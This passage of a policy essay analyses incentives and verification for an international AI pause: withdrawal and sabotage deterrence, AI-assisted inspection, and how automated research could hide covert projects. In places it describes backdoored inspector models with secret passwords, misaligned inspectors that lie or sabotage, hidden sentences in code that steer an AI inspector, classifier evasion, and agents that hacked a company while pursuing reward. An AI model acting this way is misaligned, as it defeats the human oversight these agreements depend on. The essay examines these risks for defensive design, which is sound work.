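A country can also be tempted to leave openly. Suppose the agreement guarantees each side half of the control, and each pays the monitoring bill of Gan's first day. Under the payoff formulas, the leader would prefer an open race if it expected to win more than about 77 percent of the control. With Z at 8, that threshold falls to about 61 percent. As AI becomes more valuable, a modest lead that once gave no reason to leave could become a good reason.

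The MIRI draft's exit terms are subject to the commitment problem. They require a withdrawing state to disable its clusters, which it would least want to do when AI had become valuable enough to justify leaving. They also require a year's notice, which gives its rivals time to prepare an attack. A government that was serious about leaving might therefore cheat first and announce its withdrawal once it was too late for the others to respond.

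States that never joined avoid the burden of inspection and can hope that others will keep the world safe. MIRI expects companies in these states to lobby against joining, since they would earn large profits from going closer to the limit and would not pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Companies in member states would then complain about the competition. Researchers might move abroad, and member states might secretly send forbidden work there.

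MIRI proposes rewarding countries that join and penalizing those that don't. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. Outsiders would face import bans on their AI services and lose their chip supplies while their existing chips wore out. Both incentives grow stronger as AI becomes more valuable, so rising stakes may well favor joining for a country with few chips, and a small country has little chance of winning a race anyway.

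The exception is an outsider with enough hardware to attempt superintelligence. MIRI warns that a state might "dash for the finish line" if it thought it could get there before anyone could stop it. Members that had their own chips and doubted they could stop the project might then leave and race too, which could end the agreement even though every member would have preferred to keep it. MIRI thinks a state with little compute would need many years of research to make up for its lack of chips, but it also says that enforcing a pause gets harder the longer governments wait.

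### Preventive sabotage

States could also respond to a breakout by sabotaging it instead of restarting a race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. A state that expects this response has less reason to make such a bid.

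In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so governments should take steps to turn that impulse into stable deterrence.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND author, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that the threat would work only if there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time to prevent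 superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney are also skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and the authors think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Rising stakes would therefore make sabotage more likely and the threat of it more credible.

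A pause agreement would answer some of the objections to MAIM. It would set an agreed limit, so governments wouldn't have to invent a reason to attack, and inspections would give them better evidence that a rival had crossed it. A covert project might occupy only a few buildings, which would make it a plausible target once somebody found it. But a great power that openly left the agreement and restarted all of its data centers would have the hundreds of targets that RAND's author describes.

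Sabotage could also help where the threat to race fails, because it doesn't require the responding country to build dangerous AI itself. But sabotage that only destroys the project and returns both countries to the pause is a lighter punishment than a race. With Gan's baseline payoffs, the cheating country loses only the 0.8 it spent on development and ends up with 1.7, compared with 1.0 after a race. To deter cheating, inspectors would then have to catch 47 percent of violations in time, compared with 32 percent when the punishment is a race. Governments that relied on sabotage would need better monitoring or an additional penalty.

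Defending against sabotage can itself damage an agreement. Mueller lists concealing facilities, hardening them and building spares among the defenses against preventive attack. A state could have honest reasons for all of these, but inspectors searching for a covert project would look for concealment and spare sites. Leaving data centers exposed would reassure a rival but also invite attack. Mueller acknowledges that a state can't maximize both protection and vulnerability. Small, deniable attacks are especially hard to deter, and a state that was losing might accept damage to its own AI sector in exchange for greater damage to its rival's.

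In their essays in the same collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether slowing down would ease these fears. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before very capable AI arrives, when states can misjudge each other. She argues that a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed makes companies and governments cut corners. A pause would lengthen the period that worries Kreps, so it would need inspections good enough to reduce the uncertainty as well as slow development. With poor inspections, it could leave governments afraid of each other for longer.

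### How governments reacted in 2026

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI has been rising. They cite the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, the safety institutes that followed, and polls showing public concern. This is reasonable evidence that more people worry about AI. But their model depends just as much on the winner's advantage, and they don't measure whether governments' estimates of that advantage rose too. Their evidence therefore doesn't show whether capability gains made governments more cautious or more competitive in practice.

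The events of 2026 suggest that rising stakes can either strengthen or weaken the incentive to comply. In the spring, Anthropic's Mythos exceeded what METR's test of long tasks could reliably measure. Governments could see that gain as a reason to slow down or as proof that a lead is valuable. Muhammad Amir writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* that in June the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. If that account is right, Washington was willing to impose a halt when it saw a specific danger. Amir also reports Anthropic's observation that the flagged vulnerability could already be reproduced in rival systems, which shows how little a government gains by stopping one company.

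In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of the hack as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Such an incident should make building AI seem more dangerous even without a rival, and in Gan's formulas this kind of fear helps an agreement most. The hack also showed what such agents could do to an enemy's computers.

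Trump's public response that autumn emphasized the prize. Rendall and colleagues quote him, from a September New York Times report, as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He refused to slow American development, yet his government opened talks with China on AI risks the same month. A government might act this way because it takes both the prize and the danger seriously, or because it wants to win and sees little to lose in talks, which, unlike a pause, don't require it to slow development.

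It is unclear from these events how much the new capabilities changed either government's thinking, because company lobbying, domestic politics and trade negotiations all changed over the same months. Trump may also have aimed his slogans at voters or at Beijing. There is even less evidence about the Chinese leadership's private views. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American leaders may be responding to a race that their own statements help to create.

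Amir expects governments to refuse a pause because they increasingly connect AI with survival and military advantage. He thinks they will accept limits that help each side whatever the other does, such as keeping humans in charge of lethal force. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent reported an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which fits this prediction. A pause is harder to accept because a state that stops at the agreed limit benefits only if its rival stops too.

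## How AI could make monitoring cheaper and more trusted

A government that will stop only if its rival stops needs a way to check that the rival has stopped. Inspections can do this, but they cost money and expose secrets. AI might reduce both the expense and the exposure. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible for more than a year longer. Much of monitoring is reading images, records and code in bulk, which existing AI models can do cheaply.

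Secrecy is the harder problem because human inspectors still remember what they saw once they leave. The parties could in principle erase an AI inspector's memory.

### What AI could add to each task

Inspectors first have to find the buildings that contain AI chips. AI can search satellite images and electricity records for a whole country far faster than human analysts can. But a 1,000-chip cluster with the same cooling equipment as a supermarket looks like a supermarket to AI and human analysts alike, so better image reading alone would probably not help inspectors find much smaller clusters.

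Combining weak clues should help more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 5 million commercial buildings and a program that analyzes power use wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them. Inspectors would have to check 5,000 innocent buildings. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). If a second clue, such as deliveries of electronics, had the same error rate and independent errors, both clues would flag only five innocent buildings. Real clues overlap, because a factory that uses a lot of power may also buy a lot of electronics, so the true number would be between five and 5,000.

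*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors should mainly track chips instead of looking for data centers. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. At the time, more than 80 percent of data center power went to work other than AI. The paper suggests that drones from several countries could follow lithography machines and finished chips in transit, and that AI models trusted by both sides could monitor security video from data centers. AI could also compare factory output with sales records and declared stocks. These methods would not locate chips that disappeared from the records years ago.

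Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are computing. One method gives them temporary access to a data center's code, so they know which job is running while they measure power draw and network traffic. They use these measurements to train a classifier, a program that learns to recognize the approved jobs, and then give up their access to the code. After that, the classifier raises an alarm if the chips stop behaving like any approved job.

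The temporary access matters because a cheat can disguise its work. In Scher and Thiergart's example, training uses 40 percent of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20 percent. A cheat could make training look like inference by slowing it to 20 percent, though it would then take twice as long. Imitating the detailed pattern of a particular approved job is much harder. Earlier studies managed to classify jobs by such patterns, but nobody in those studies was trying to fool the classifier.

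MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that relies less on AI. Devices called network taps record the data traveling between chips, and the owner commits to those records so that it can't change them later. Inspectors then pick records at random and check them in rooms with no outside connection. If a forbidden training run left 300 separate records and inspectors checked a random 1 percent of all records, they would have a 95 percent chance of checking at least one of the 300:

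chance of checking at least one = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Even an unreliable AI classifier could help detect serious violations. Scher and Thiergart point out that such a violation would take many requests to a model, and catching one would be enough. However, the large number of requests would not help if the violator found a way of phrasing them that always got past the classifier.

Research is harder to audit than computing, but AI could make auditing it easier. AI agents produce a written record as they do research, so as companies hand over more of their research to agents, more of it is recorded. Scher and Thiergart propose storing the logs of every AI system that works on algorithms or chip design and giving a trusted verifier access to them. People couldn't read that much text, so other AI models would have to do most of the reading. A project could still avoid this monitoring by running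 its agents on chips that nobody was logging.

AI could also help secure the monitoring equipment. Before installing a device, both sides could have AI models search it for flaws. For software, AI could write a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. A small, simple program can check such a proof, so neither side has to trust the AI that wrote it. But a proof about software doesn't protect against attacks on the chip that runs it. AI Frontiers mentions attackers who physically extract a chip's secret key or use lasers to flip individual bits. A government can patch a program quickly, but replacing monitoring hardware in thousands of data centers would probably take years.

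### Why states refuse inspectors

States have often turned down inspections that would have let them avoid an expensive arms race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this as a conflict between transparency and security. An inspector who sees enough to be sure a state is complying may also learn how to attack it.

After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though, Coe and Vaynman argue, it had nothing to hide. Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured the world that Iraq had given up its weapons programs, and the remaining doubt contributed to the 2003 war. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem among the great powers between the world wars and between the superpowers in the Cold War. Together, the three cases account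 for almost 40 percent of all the world's arming in the past two centuries.

Their model shows what better monitoring could change. One state might secretly arm, and the other can only watch from outside, with satellites and spies. Leaving out a small discount for delay, an agreement can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects it if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and also the most the watching state can offer as a reward for complying. G is how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if it is caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheat should expect to lose, and the right side is what it should expect to gain.

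Suppose, using invented numbers, that λ = 0.1, S = 5, G = 20 and k = 0.5. The agreement then holds if τ is at least 22 percent. If satellites and spies would detect only 15 percent of secret programs in each period, the states need inspectors. If AI raised that to 25 percent by extracting more information from the same images and records, the states could have an agreement without admitting inspectors. That would be a large benefit, because most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

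When outside monitoring isn't enough, a state has to let the other state inspect it more closely. This raises τ, but it also improves the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict. If it improves them too much, the inspecting state does better by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned. An ideal inspector would raise τ without revealing anything else.

### How an AI inspector would work

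Scher and Thiergart suggest that rival countries could jointly build an "evaluations bot", which would test a country's secret AI models and report only the results. The same idea could cover other inspections. A full procedure might go as follows:

1. The two governments agree on a question with a short answer, such as whether any job in a facility exceeded the training limit.
2. Both examine the AI model that will do the inspecting, along with its code and training data. They test it on records in which they have planted violations.
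3. They install the model on isolated computers in a sealed facility. Each side checks that nobody has swapped it by comparing its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
4. The inspected government supplies its secret records. The model reads them and asks for anything that seems to be missing.
5. The model answers the question, and both sides watch as technicians wipe the computers' memory.

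Limiting the monitoring model to yes-or-no answers protects secrets because each answer carries at most one bit of information. If the model answered 1,000 questions in a year, at most 125 bytes would leave the facility. The weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 billion bytes, so nobody could steal such a model this way. A single answer could still reveal something valuable, such as whether a country has 50,000 spare chips for its army, so the inspected government would need to approve every question.

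By contrast, Scher and Thiergart suggest that human inspectors with access to the same code might have to live on site, with limited contact with their own country, until what they had seen was out of date. By their estimate, that could take anywhere from months to a couple of years, so few engineers would want the job.

The procedure works less well when the AI answers "no". The accused government will say that the model made a mistake, and its rival will want to see the evidence. For a similar system, Scher and Thiergart suggest that an isolated multinational committee review whatever the AI flags. Its members would then see some of the secrets that the AI was supposed to protect, though fewer people would learn secrets than without the AI. If the model checked a billion records and wrongly flagged one in a million, the committee would have to review 1,000 innocent records.

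### Better analysis also reveals more

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and reaches a less hopeful conclusion. AI that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is also better at working out other things from the same data. A series of harmless-looking compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's chips are. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images and job advertisements, and could also store them to analyze again years later with better AI.

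Daley describes a feedback loop. A government that fears such inferences hands over less data. This leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, so its rival demands more access, and the government's fears grow. A better monitor can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

This is a strong argument against systems that continuously send data to the other side. It seems weaker against an inspector that keeps the data in a sealed room, answers one question and then has its memory erased. Daley's own remedy is similar. He wants monitoring systems to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected government verify what they collected, kept and passed on. He calls this "filterability" and says nobody yet knows whether it is possible against a hostile state. Filterability also wouldn't limit what a rival can infer from its own satellites and spies.

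### What researchers have tested

A complete AI inspector of this kind is still a proposal, but researchers have developed and tested some of the parts. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one party run a program on its private data and show the other only the result. The other party can still verify that the right program ran on the right data. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced the information leaking from six narrow verification tasks, but cautions that this doesn't show leaks can be measured and reduced in a whole inspection system facing a hostile state.

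Another approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines whether this could work for claims made by AI, such as a judgment, based on confidential medical records, that a worker is fit for duty. Ideally, the proof would also be quick to check, but the paper cites earlier work that found limits on quick checking for some kinds of computation, even when nothing has to stay secret.

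*Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. It measured how much confidential information ten AI models disclosed in a supposedly secure computing environment. In one condition, the models had only a written claim that the environment was secure. In another, they also saw that it had passed an attestation check, which is technical evidence of what a computer is running. A sensible agent should share more when it has better evidence. Seven models did, though the increase ranged from almost nothing for GPT-5.2 to more than double for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 disclosed less after the check than with the claim alone.

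An AI inspector would have a different job, and its builders could train it for that. But it would still have to judge whether the room and the records in front of it are genuine, and these models responded inconsistently to good evidence about their surroundings.

Engineers are also testing equipment that would supply inspectors with evidence. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, which uses network taps and repeats some of the computations to check them. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. This is the right kind of test, but it covers one research cluster, which is much smaller than a national fleet of data centers.

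### Reasons to distrust the inspector

Whoever trains an AI inspector could give it a hidden loyalty. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers can train a model to ignore its rules when given a secret password. The other side could test the model for months without guessing the password.

One way around this is for each country to build the AI that monitors the other. Scher and Thiergart describe such an arrangement for classifiers that screen what people ask an AI model and what it answers. The monitoring country builds the classifier, so it has no reason to fear that the classifier secretly favors its rival. The inspected country runs it on its own premises and lets out only the result, "permitted" or "not permitted". Scher and Thiergart estimate that the screening would cost less than 10 percent as much as running the model. The inspected country wouldn't be allowed to study how the classifier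 makes its decisions, since that would help it cheat. It would therefore have to worry that the classifier was built to answer "not permitted" without good reason, giving the monitoring country an excuse to send in human inspectors. A yearly limit on follow-up inspections would reduce that danger.

An honest AI inspector may be easier to deceive than to corrupt. A cheat could supply false records, or hide a sentence in its code that tells the model to report no violation. Scher and Thiergart say that models need to resist such tricks much better before anyone can rely on them. The best protection is probably to take the evidence directly from the hardware. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a forum version of the network-tap proposal, proposes several further defenses, such as having different kinds of trusted computer repeat the same calculation and having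 inspectors account for all of a facility's resources. These measures make false records harder to produce, but they don't help with chips that inspectors don't know about.

The inspector might also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its builders didn't intend. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility that such an AI would sabotage the agreement. The sealed room limits this risk, because a model with no network connection, no lasting memory and a one-word answer can do little except lie. The parties could plant violations among real records to catch a model that lies, but this might fail if the model could recognize the planted ones. Scher and Thiergart also think current tests can't establish how a model is inclined to behave. Using several unrelated models would lower the risk, unless they had all learned the same faults from similar training data.

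Finally, the agreement might forbid the AI needed to enforce it. If governments paused AI development before any model could do the inspections, they would have to accept weaker inspections or make an exception to their own rules. An exception would be dangerous because a government could steal or copy the inspection model and start a covert project with more advanced AI. Delaying the pause until better inspection models existed would give everyone a more advanced starting point.

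This problem looks manageable for most inspection work. Reading logs and comparing records doesn't require a model beyond the 2026 frontier, and the parties could adapt an existing one. The MIRI draft allows up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model, subject to approval. That is about 28 hours on 1,000 H100s, a lot for teaching a model one narrow task. The problem is more serious for an inspector that has to outwit a great power's best engineers. Scher and Thiergart add that a model capable enough for some tasks may not be trustworthy enough to do them.

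### Doing it with people

AI Frontiers argues that governments could monitor AI companies without new technology by putting human inspectors inside them, a plan it calls "Whole-Lab Inspection." Most of the companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. Inspectors could start with the workloads that use the most compute and ask the people running them what they are for. AI would only flag documents for a human to review.

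Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 estimates, which they call rough, also suggest that methods relying on people could be ready sooner than others.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews with AI researchers | High | Under 1 year |
| Recognizing approved jobs by their power use and network traffic | High | Under 2 years |
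| Slow connections that allow inference but not large training runs | High | Under 2 years |
| Classifiers that screen requests and answers | Medium | 1 to 2 years |
| AI that works on secret data and reports only a result | Medium | 1 to 4 years |
| Logs of all AI used in chip and algorithm research | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| AI with mathematical proofs of safe behavior | Medium | 3 to 15 years |
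| Models trained never to help break a treaty | Medium | 1 to perhaps 100 years |

By these estimates, an AI inspector could be ready between late 2025 and late 2028 if somebody made a serious effort to build it. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they survey need years of development, which seems to contradict AI Frontiers. But they also say that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. A government that lets inspectors walk around and read everything doesn't need a device to protect its secrets, but it has to accept that the inspectors will learn some of them.

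AI Frontiers argues that this loss of secrecy matters little because the secrets are leaking anyway. Employees change jobs, companies share breakthroughs on internal chat, and foreign governments can bribe staff or hack networks. This is a fair point about training methods, but it doesn't answer Coe and Vaynman's concern about military weakness. Inspectors could learn things that don't circulate on a company's chat, such as which power line feeds a data center or which clusters serve the intelligence agencies.

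States have accepted similar risks before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that governments allowed cameras and inspectors near sensitive centrifuge designs, with many precautions. Nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centers away from military bases so that inspections expose less, and think this could be done within two years.

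Human inspectors with AI reading aids therefore look like the better plan for commercial laboratories, because governments could start immediately. An AI inspector would be most useful where a government won't admit foreigners, such as at a cluster that runs both commercial and military work. Without one, the parties would have to leave those clusters out of the agreement, and a government that wanted to cheat could run its project there. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that investing in verification now can make later agreements possible by reducing their cost and the security concerns. An AI inspector seems a good candidate for such investment, as long as governments don't delay inspections until it is ready.

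### AI that enforces the treaty

Some proposals would use AI to enforce the agreement as well as to monitor compliance. In the mildest version, countries train their ordinary AI models to refuse to help anyone violate the agreement. A covert project that used those models for research would then lose much of its research capacity. This would be cheap because companies already train models to follow rules of behavior.

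The rule would have to withstand a government's attempts to remove it. Scher and Thiergart note that most research on protecting models against retraining assumes an attacker with less than 1 percent of the compute used for the original training, whereas a state might spend more than the original training cost. Treaty rules also change, so the model would have to accept genuine amendments and reject fake ones. A government may also not want its own AI to put a treaty above the national interest. To check that a rival had installed the rule, inspectors would have to repeat parts of the training, look for hidden passwords and confirm that the finished model was the one in use. The estimate of "1 to perhaps 100 years" reflects how much harder these problems may become as AI gets more capable.

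A stronger version would be a jointly built system that could act, for example by shutting down chips it judged to be breaking the rules. Two rivals would then have to trust the same machine, which has little precedent. *Who Watches?*, an Uppsala University study of past arms control, found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 verification arrangements between two states. Shared or outside inspectors were much more common in agreements with many members, where they accounted for 47 percent of arrangements.

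The hardware would also be a problem. *If you can't trust then verify* says that the United States and Russia never agreed on a computer chip that both could trust, despite decades of talks, because each feared that the other's spies would tamper with the design. Since each trusted its own chips, the two governments might run a copy of the same system on each side's hardware and have it act only if both copies gave the same result. This would protect each side against the other's tampering, but it would also let either side block enforcement by making its own copy give a different result.

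Giving the system the power to act also makes its mistakes more harmful. Diplomats can dispute an inspector's false report of a violation, but an enforcer that makes the same mistake turns off a country's hospitals and banks along with the suspected project. The parties would need a way to overrule the system quickly, yet a country that was cheating would use that override to keep its project running.

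Above all, both governments would need to know that a very capable AI would keep to its purpose for years, even if one of them tried to subvert it. Researchers can't establish this today, and a pause is supposed to give them time to learn how. During the pause, it would be safer to leave automatic enforcement to simple programs that people can check line by line, such as one that prevents a chip from running a job unless both governments have approved it. AI could then flag suspicious cases, and officials could decide how to respond.

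## How AI changes what a covert project needs

Inspectors can look for a covert project's chips and power supply, or for the people who work on it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the best ways to find such a project. Plausibly only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, so governments could monitor many of them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that intelligence agencies might watch a rival's AI researchers for sudden changes in behavior that point to secret work.

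AI could remove much of this evidence. Scher argues that most AI research now needs both human experts and compute, but would need only compute once AI systems were good enough at doing it. A government could then run copies of a model instead of recruiting hundreds of experts and keeping them quiet for years. The chips would still need electricity and cooling, but fewer people would know what they were for.

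### How staff numbers affect secrecy

Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in any given year, whatever the others do. This figure is purely illustrative. The chance that at least one of them reveals the project is

chance of exposure = 1 − 0.99^(people × years)

A project with 500 people would have about a 99 percent chance of being exposed within a year. The chance would be 39 percent with 50 people and 10 percent with 10 people. Scher and colleagues think hundreds of people are critical to today's frontier work, so the 99 percent figure is probably the closest of the three for a project whose researchers are all human.

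In the formula, the chance of exposure depends on the total number of person-years. Ten people who work for ten years have a 63 percent chance of exposing the project, the same as 100 people who work for one year. Limits on chips therefore help even against a tiny team, because they slow the project and give its members more time to reveal it.

The true rate could be far below 1 percent. Grimes (2016) estimated the rate in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* from three exposed American secrets: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it became public. The resulting rates range from about 0.0004 to 0.025 percent per person per year. The table compares the highest rate with the illustrative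 1 percent.

| People who know | Exposed within 1 year at 1% | Exposed within 10 years at 1% | Exposed within 1 year at 0.025% | Exposed within 10 years at 0.025% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | Almost 100% | 12% | 71% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% | 1% | 12% |
| 10 | 10% | 63% | 0.2% | 2% |

Grimes meant his estimates as lower bounds. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 NSA employees, although far fewer probably knew about the program. But he studied only secrets that came out, which could make his rates too high. If the low rates are roughly right, whistleblowers could never be relied on to expose a covert project in time for a government to respond, so AI weakens inspection less than the 1 percent example suggests.

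### Why the odds may be different in practice

People on the same project share managers, guards and fears, so their decisions to talk aren't independent. Suppose half of all covert projects control their staff so tightly that nobody ever talks, and in the other half each person has a 2 percent chance of talking each year. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance that a 500-person project is exposed within a year falls from 99 percent to 50 percent. For a 10-person project, it falls only from 10 percent to 9 percent. Here too, cutting staff helps the cheat less than the simple formula suggests.

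The rate may also change with the size of the team. A government that needs only ten experts can pick the ones it trusts most, while one that needs 500 has less choice. But each member of a small team probably knows more about the project, so a defector could tell inspectors more.

The kinds of jobs AI replaces also matter. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that at least 90 percent of the whistleblowers in its sample were insiders, and that about four-fifths of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. An automated project could do without many of its mid-level researchers, who are also the people most likely to understand what it is doing.

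At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Scher and colleagues hope that people on a secret project would also blow the whistle under their draft agreement, because they may themselves fear superintelligence. Replacing these people with an AI model would remove that check, unless the model's developers had trained it to refuse forbidden research and the covert project had failed to undo the training.

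Someone who decides to talk still has to reach the right people. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the first reports went to somebody inside the organization. In a state-run covert project, such a report would mainly warn the managers about a potential leaker. At least 57 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats. The sample includes only successful, well-known cases, nearly three-quarters of them in the United States, so it can't show how often insiders stay silent or what they would do in China.

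*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a state might block or alter a whistleblower's messages. It suggests that employees visit a building secured by the other side, all for the same length of time so that nobody stands out. This could work at a declared laboratory, but it wouldn't help with a project that inspectors don't know exists, since they wouldn't know whom to invite.

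Governments could try to make the remaining insiders more willing to talk. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers' families. In the simple formula, raising each insider's yearly chance of talking from 1 to 2 percent helps inspectors about as much as doubling the project's staff, so a generous reward could make up for some of the people AI replaces.

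### Existing models as a research staff

A covert project can replace researchers with AI only if it has a capable enough model. Training one from scratch could take the kind of large run that inspectors are trying to find. Using an existing model avoids that run.

Open-weight models are the easiest to get, since anybody can download them, and governments can't recall them. They also aren't far behind the best closed models. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), Epoch AI found in 2024 that they trailed by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the more recent gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

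A pause's effect on the gap between open models and the best models depends on its rules. If an agreement only stopped companies from going beyond the best existing model, open developers could keep improving until they caught up, which might happen within a year at their recent pace. A covert project could then download models about as capable as any the agreement allowed.

Stricter rules, such as the MIRI draft's limits on everyone's training, would preserve more of the gap between open and closed models. Years later, open models might still be less capable than closed models were when the pause began. But this would work only if companies had not already released the weights of their best models, and if better methods did not let small legal training runs catch up.

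A pause would also make stolen weights more valuable. When companies release better models every few months, a stolen model soon falls behind. During a pause, it could remain one of the best in the world for years. Thieves would have more time to steal the weights, though the owners would also have more time to improve their security. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping weights in a few closely guarded buildings, but they cite work suggesting that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop.

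Scher doubts that company security would hold against a well-resourced state. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes cyber-espionage organizations with 1,000 or more staff, which can attack a network, recruit insiders and tamper with hardware at the same time. A government with a leading AI company on its territory might not need to steal a model, since it could order the company to hand over a copy.

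### Attacks on weights and monitoring data

AI could make much more common the kind of large operation that very few institutions can mount today. Scher and Thiergart's example of a top-priority state operation involves roughly 1,000 people, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. They think that if AI reached the level of human experts, such an operation might instead use 100,000 AI systems.

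Some of these operations might be supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or suppliers it trusts. AI companies and inspection agencies would both be exposed, because both depend on outside suppliers.

A successful cyberattack on an AI company could give a covert project the model weights it needs, and one on inspectors could ruin their evidence. Cameras, power meters and computing logs rely on software, and an attacker who changed their records could hide forbidden work or make an innocent rival look guilty. Even an attack that changed nothing could do damage, because inspectors who found signs of a break-in would no longer know which earlier records to trust. A government accused of cheating could also claim that somebody had faked the evidence.

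### What a covert project would still need

A covert project needs chips to run its AI researchers and test their ideas, however few people it employs. Some of this testing requires few chips. Scher notes that about half of the innovations Barnett studied took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, far too few for inspectors to find. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, and several of the most important past advances had benefits that depended on the scale of training. A project that wanted to surpass the frontier would therefore probably need a larger cluster, which is easier to find.

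A covert project would also need people to install the chips, people to maintain and guard the building, and officials to approve the money. Some of them might never learn the site's purpose but could still notice something odd. Intelligence agencies could look for these people, or pose as chip sellers to catch the buyers.

Inference also leaves evidence if the project uses chips that inspectors monitor. Scher suggests that classifiers used to screen requests and answers could also look for forbidden research. Many AI companies already screen for other prohibited uses, so adding AI research to the list should be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covers everything would be much harder. People would probably object less to monitoring AI systems this closely than to monitoring human researchers this closely.

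Another option is to let chips run only approved models, which would prevent a project from using stolen weights on monitored hardware. Scher warns that the closest precedent, copy protection for films and software, has a poor record. Neither measure works on hidden chips. Because inference takes relatively few chips, governments would have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster to rule out AI systems secretly doing research.

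Cyber tools can also help those searching for a covert project. A project that relies on AI researchers keeps its plans, code and results on computers, so a rival intelligence agency that broke in might learn more than one defector could tell it. Scher and Thiergart expect that AI could strengthen some verification methods as well as threaten them. But inspectors would have to adopt the new tools quickly, and a covert project could start using them without waiting for other governments to agree.

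Human sources would still matter. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make them more important by flooding the world with disinformation and possibly making electronic communications less secure. It also suggests that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign case officers will operate. If both happen and a covert project also automates its research, case officers would have fewer people to recruit inside the project and more trouble meeting them, while other governments would rely more on their information.

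### Whether evasion or detection will improve faster

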